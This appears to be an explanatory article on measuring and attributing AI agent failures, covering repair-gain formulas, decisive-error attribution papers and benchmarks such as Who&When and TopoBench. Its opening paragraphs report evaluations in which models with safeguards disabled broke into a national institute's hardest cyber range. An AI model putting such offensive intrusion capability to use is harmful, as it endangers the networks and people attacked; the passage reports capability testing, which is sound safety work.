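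A model's failure on every attempt may be a poor guide to how the next model will do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on the institute's hardest cyber range, with the models' safeguards disabled. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs, which puts its success rate at 78% or more with 95% confidence. A setup error gave the models more initial access than intended, so the rate might be lower on the range as designed.

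Milestones along a single planned attack would have measured progress poorly here, because AISI had not deliberately planted a way into Zero Energy and the models found routes that its designers had not put there. Recording failures along one route would have left the others untested. For a range like this, it makes more sense to score progress by what the agent controls, such as the number of machines or its level of access, than by the steps it took.

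Cyber ranges also use a supplied start. AISI notes that its ranges begin after the attacker has gained network access, and that they have lacked active defenders. Success there doesn't show that the model could break in from outside or avoid detection. But repeated failure from such a favourable position is better evidence of inability than repeated failure from outside, where the model may never get far enough to use the skills being tested.

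## Predicting what a repair will gain

An engineer who has time for only one repair wants to know how many more runs would succeed after it. The table for the sales task contains enough to calculate this under two assumptions: a run succeeds only if it gets every step right, and errors at different steps are independent. The success rate S is then the product of (1 − h) over all the steps. Removing every error at a step with conditional error rate h takes that step's factor out of the product, so success rises from S to

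S / (1 − h)

At present, 252 of 1,000 runs succeed.

| Step | First errors | Conditional error rate | Chance of getting all later steps right | Successes gained by a perfect repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 300 | 30% | 36% | 108 |
| Plan | 140 | 20% | 45% | 63 |
| Calculate | 140 | 25% | 60% | 84 |
| Report | 168 | 40% | 100% | 168 |

Repairing Read lets 300 more runs past the first step, but only 36% of them get through the other three, so the repair gains 108 successes. Repairing Report gains 168, because it is the last step and all the runs that fail there would succeed. Choosing Read because it has more first errors would therefore gain 60 fewer successes. The gain from repairing a step is its number of first errors times the chance of getting all later steps right. This equals S × h/(1 − h), where S is the current number of successes and h is the step's conditional error rate,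 so ranking repairs by gain gives the same order as ranking steps by h.

Few repairs remove every error. A repair that removes half the errors at Report gains 84 successes, which is half the gain from a complete repair of Report and less than the gain from a complete repair of Read. The effects of repairs also multiply, so repairing both Read and Report would bring the total to 600 successes, a gain of 348, although the separate gains add up to only 276.

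The same calculation works for kinds of error. In the earlier example of an agent that makes three tool calls, 450 of 1,000 runs succeed, 305 have a wrong tool as their first error, and 245 have wrong arguments as their first error. Removing either kind of error would raise the number of successes to 684, if the corrected calls contain no other error. The gains are equal because the two kinds have the same three error rates across the calls, but in opposite order.

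### New errors after a repair

Suppose the engineer repairs Read completely and makes another 1,000 runs.

| Step | First errors before | Share of failures before | First errors after | Share of failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 300 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| Plan | 140 | 19% | 200 | 31% |
| Calculate | 140 | 19% | 200 | 31% |
| Report | 168 | 22% | 240 | 38% |

Planning errors have risen by 43%, although the model plans exactly as well as before. The 300 runs that used to fail at Read now reach Plan, and 60 of them go wrong there. A reviewer who read 100 failures from each version would find about 19 planning errors before the repair and 31 after it. The engineer might conclude that the repair damaged the model's planning, and undo it.

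The same distortion affects comparisons between model versions. Suppose a new version never misreads the table and also plans better, with an error rate of 16% instead of 20%. In 1,000 runs it makes 160 planning errors, compared with 140 for the old version. Its error rate at Plan would have to be below 14% for the count to fall.

The conditional error rate is a better check, but it can also rise without any change in how the model plans. The 300 runs that used to fail at Read may be on harder tasks. If they go wrong at Plan 30% of the time, Plan's overall rate rises from 20% to 23%. To find out whether the repair did harm, the engineer should compare the two versions on tasks where the old version usually read the table correctly.

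### When the formula fails

A more general formula shows where the simple one can go wrong:

gain = d × (g − r)

Here d is the number of runs whose first error is at the step, g is the fraction of them that would succeed without that error, and r is the fraction that succeed despite it. The simple formula sets r to zero and assumes the repaired runs would do as well at later steps as the runs that reached those steps without the repair.

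That second assumption fails if errors are linked. In the invented test with 500 easy and 500 hard tasks, the error rate at each of the four steps is 5% on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones, and 472 runs succeed. Repairing any one step would gain 65 successes. But the simple formula, applied to the pooled error rates, predicts a gain of 137 for step 1 and 65 for step 4. It overestimates the gain for step 1 because 200 of the 225 runs that fail there are on hard tasks, which have only a 22% chance of getting through the other three steps. An engineer who can tell easy tasks from hard ones can get the right answer by calculating the gain separately for each group.

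Without an assumption about how the rescued runs would end, repairing Read could gain anywhere from 0 to 300 successful runs. Repairing Report would gain exactly 168, because no steps follow it. Read would be the better repair only if more than 56% of the rescued runs went on to succeed. Currently, 36% of the runs that get past Read succeed.

Recovery reduces the gain, because some runs succeed despite the error. If 10% of the runs that misread the sales table recovered, and the other figures stayed the same, repairing Read would gain 78 successes instead of 108.

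A repair can also change later steps. A longer prompt about reading the table might leave the model fewer tokens for its report. If that raised Report's error rate from 40% to 50%, repairing Read would gain only 48 successes.

When tasks earn partial credit, an early repair can gain more than the formula predicts. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites a test called ChainSWE, in which coding agents fix several bugs in one program. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a correct version of the program, and 36.5% when they started from the results of earlier work. Preventing an early error in ChainSWE would also improve the score on later bugs.

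### The decisive error

Where runs recover from errors or contain several, it may be better to repair the decisive error, the earliest one whose correction alone would have made the run succeed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposed this idea and introduced the Who&When collection of failed runs. The test replaces a mistaken action with a correct one, keeps the earlier steps, and adjusts the later ones. The mistake was decisive if the run then succeeds.

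Suppose the model copies 180 from the sales table as 130, then corrects it while planning. Its plan is correct, but it gets 440 instead of 450 when adding the figures and reports an average of 147. The first error is at Read, but the decisive error is at Calculate, so preventing the misreading would not have changed the answer.

Take the run from the start, in which the model planned to divide by four and also added the figures to 440. Correcting only the plan gives 147, and correcting only the sum gives 112.5. Either error is enough to cause failure, so neither is decisive while the other remains. But a model given the corrected plan might not repeat the addition error, so the result depends on whether the evaluator keeps the original later steps or has the model redo them.

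| Treatment of the steps after the corrected plan | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the wrong sum | 147, wrong |
| Let the model carry them out again | Right in about 45% of attempts |
| Make them all correct | 150, right |

Zhang and colleagues write that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this describes the last row, and it would make the first error decisive in almost every run, including the one where the model corrected its misreading. They can't mean this, since they also point out that not every mistake leads to failure.

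The middle row is the useful one for predicting what a repair will gain, because a repaired system also has to complete the later steps itself. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error this way, with the system running again from the corrected step. Since the outcome varies between attempts, an evaluator needs several attempts and should report how much the correction raises the chance of success.

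The Who&When labels come from the judgment of three experts, not from such tests. The experts read the traces and judged which correction would have helped, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. When Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model trace the same errors back, it found an earlier origin in 37 of 88 runs. A successor, Who&When Pro, replays a successful run up to some step and inserts one error, so the cause of the failure is known, but every failure it produces has a single, artificial cause.

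### Several decisive errors in one run

Some runs have more than one decisive error. Suppose a model misreads a figure and then overlooks the mistake in a final check against the table. Preventing either error would have saved the run. Papers from 2026 handle such cases in different ways.

Jin and colleagues choose the earliest decisive error, and so does *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026). This gives each run one label, which makes automatic methods easy to score. But a count of these labels has the same weakness as a first-error count, because a late error is not counted in any run where an earlier one was also decisive. An engineer would not learn from the count that a better final check could rescue many of the runs.

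Xia and colleagues have a language model judge what a correction would do, without making the correction. They argue that replays give unstable results because changing one step also changes later prompts and tool outputs. This instability is a reason to repeat each replay rather than avoid replays, since a repaired agent will face the same variation.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also relies on a model's judgment. If several repairs seem able to make a failed run succeed, its rules give priority to the step that introduced the error over steps that passed it on or exposed it, which in the example is the misreading. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but the final check may be easier to repair and may then catch other errors too.

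For runs that no single correction would save, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the correction that most reduces the chance of failure. In the run with the wrong plan and the wrong sum, correcting the plan and letting the model continue lowers that chance from 100% to 55%, while correcting the sum does not lower it. Of these rules, this one is closest to what an engineer needs, because the reduction is the expected gain for that run. However, a language model simulates the corrected run, and the method scores how closely the simulated outcome resembles the right answer, so a wrong answer that is close to the right one can count as progress.

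*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists several plausible attributions instead of choosing one. Three experts independently marked the steps they thought had caused failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2% and only one marked 56.1%. Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of a good strategy. For example, one analyst may expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt to write code.

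The benchmark's recommendation is to start by repairing the steps marked by the most experts. Agreement shows that a step was clearly bad, but not how many runs a repair would save. The agreement figures also don't separate legitimate differences of opinion from mistakes by the experts. Testing each plausible correction and counting every one that rescues a run is a better way to predict gains, even though the counts will add up to more than the number of failures.

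### Restarting failed runs

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* compares first-error labels with the results of restarting the agent. Four language models marked the first mistake in failed coding runs, and the researchers estimated the agent's chance of success before and after each marked step. For 66% of the labels, the chance did not drop at that step. The models named the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers. The newest judges found mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs by one agent and in all 10 by the other.

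When a marked step shows no drop, the mistake may be harmless, the agent may usually recover from it, or the run may already have been lost. In all three cases, preventing that mistake alone would gain little. Labels from a language model are therefore a poor basis for predicting gains unless restarts confirm them.

Restarting a run from a saved state can change its behavior even when nothing is corrected. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, and restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with each other, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator, and restoring it removed the differences. The final grades never changed, and the test used a fixed script instead of a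 language model, so the effect on real agents is unknown. Still, because restored copies can agree with each other and differ from the original, an evaluator should also restart some runs without any correction and compare them with the originals.

Uncorrected restarts also matter because a second attempt may succeed by chance. To measure how often this happens, Zhu and colleagues went back to the last valid segment before each failure onset and had the model continue several times, without telling it what had gone wrong. In more than 20% of failed runs, at least one continuation reached the right answer. They infer that many failures come from the particular path the model took, not from a lack of the necessary knowledge.

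The 20% depends heavily on the number of continuations. If each has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of m succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If p is 5%, five continuations would rescue 23% of runs and 20 would rescue 64%. The share rescued also depends on the model and the problems. If the judge marks the onset too late, the model continues from a prefix that already contains the error, and the run looks less recoverable than it is. A fair comparison would include the same number of fresh attempts from the beginning, since some of those would succeed too.

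A run that could be recovered may still go unrepaired, because in normal use nobody knows which continuation is right. Zhu and colleagues built a method that tries three short continuations wherever the model is unusually uncertain and keeps the one with the least uncertainty. Near the token limit, it also stops the model from reconsidering. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 51.3% to 59.8%, but only to 53.0% when the model could keep reconsidering near the limit. Most of the gain therefore depended on ending runs in time, which would have been hard to predict from the finding that errors start early.

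### Frequent errors and harmful errors

*TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) compared how often errors occur with how much harm they do when DeepSeek V3.2 solves grid puzzles. GPT-5 mini gave up to three error labels to each of 750 reasoning traces, 455 of which ended in a wrong answer. The researchers then inserted four kinds of error into correct partial solutions covering about the first 15% of the work, and had DeepSeek V3.2 continue.

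Each condition used 300 puzzles from each of two games. In Bridges, the player connects numbered islands. In Undead, the player places monsters so that the number visible along each line of sight, including reflections in mirrors, matches a clue. With no inserted error, the model solved 66.2% of the Bridges puzzles and 44.7% of the Undead puzzles. The last two columns show how many percentage points each kind of error added to or subtracted from the solve rate, and an asterisk marks changes whose 95% interval excludes zero.

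| Kind of error | Share of failed traces with this label | Bridges | Undead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated reasoning (retrying the same moves) | 33% | −4.0 | −5.7 |
| Premature commitment (persisting with a wrong path) | 32% | −20.8* | −11.3* |
| State-tracking failure (losing track of the board) | 18% | −7.8 | −11.7* |
| Constraint forgetting (breaking a rule) | 4% | −10.6* | −11.3* |

Constraint forgetting was the rarest of the four errors and no more common in failed traces than in correct ones, yet inserting a single violation lowered accuracy by about 11 points. Repeated reasoning was the most common and had the strongest association with failure, but inserting it had no clear effect. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that neither an error's frequency nor its correlation with failure reliably predicts its causal role.

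The evidence supports this for the harm done by each error, at least for one model and two games, but the sizes of those harms are less certain. For premature commitment, the researchers replaced the whole partial solution with a wrong path, which is a bigger change than one illegal move. The limit of three labels per trace may also have hidden some of the rarer errors. Together, the two results for repeated reasoning are compatible with anything from no effect to a fall of about 10 points, so it is too early to call it harmless.

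Frequency still matters for choosing a repair because it limits the gain. Constraint forgetting appears in about 18 of the 455 failed traces, so preventing it could correct at most about 18 of the 750 runs. Premature commitment appears in about 146 failed traces and is also harmful, so it is the better target.

The study's tests of repairs allow a check of the formula. The model solved 40% of the hardest Bridges puzzles, and half of its final boards were invalid. If preventing invalid boards changed nothing else, success would rise to 40% / (1 − 0.5) = 80%. Maniparambil and colleagues gave the model tools that track the board and reject illegal moves. Invalid boards disappeared, but accuracy rose only to 46% with two of the tools and 50% with the full set. On medium puzzles, where the model solved 80% and 10% of boards were invalid, the formula predicts 89%, and the model solved 92% with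 the full set.

Each of these figures comes from only 50 puzzles, but the gap between 80% and 50% is too large to be due to chance alone. The model broke the rules on hard puzzles that it would probably have failed anyway. The tools also affected the rest of the work. With only one tool for making moves and one for drawing the board, 96% of boards were valid, but accuracy fell to 26%. The researchers attribute the fall to the extra turns and repeated backtracking.

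Prompt changes meant to repair premature commitment did no better. The researchers tried nine, including instructions to plan ahead and examples of recovering from a wrong move. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 61%, compared with 60% for the original prompt. An error can cause failures even if the available repairs don't prevent it.

### Ranking repairs and checking the forecast

An engineer can combine these methods as follows.

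1. Calculate the conditional error rate and the gain from a perfect repair for each step or kind of error, separately for easy and hard tasks if possible. Supplied starts can provide rates for steps that few runs reach.
2. For the most promising repairs, draw a random sample of runs with a first error at that step, including any that recovered. Correct the error and let the model finish. Also let it finish without the correction. The difference between the two success rates estimates g − r.
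3. Try the planned repair on that step alone to see what fraction of the errors it removes. Multiply the expected gain by that fraction, then compare it with the cost of the repair.
4. Before making the repair, write down the success rate and the error rates that it should produce.
5. Run the old and new versions on the same fresh tasks, with the same limits on tokens and time.
6. If the forecast was wrong, compare the error rates at each step. Errors that remain at the repaired step mean that the repair is incomplete. Higher rates at later steps mean that the rescued runs are harder or that the repair has side effects.

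For Read, suppose the engineer corrects 100 runs that misread the table and 36 of them succeed, while none succeed without the correction. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the forecast for all 300 such runs is a gain of 108 successes, give or take 29. This is precise enough to rank Read below Report. In the final comparison, 1,000 runs of each version give a margin of about 4 points on the difference in success rates, which is smaller than the forecast gain of 10.8 points.

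That comparison needs fresh tasks because rerunning only the failures makes any repair look good. If all the sales tasks were equally hard, about 188 of the 748 failed runs would succeed on a second attempt without any repair.
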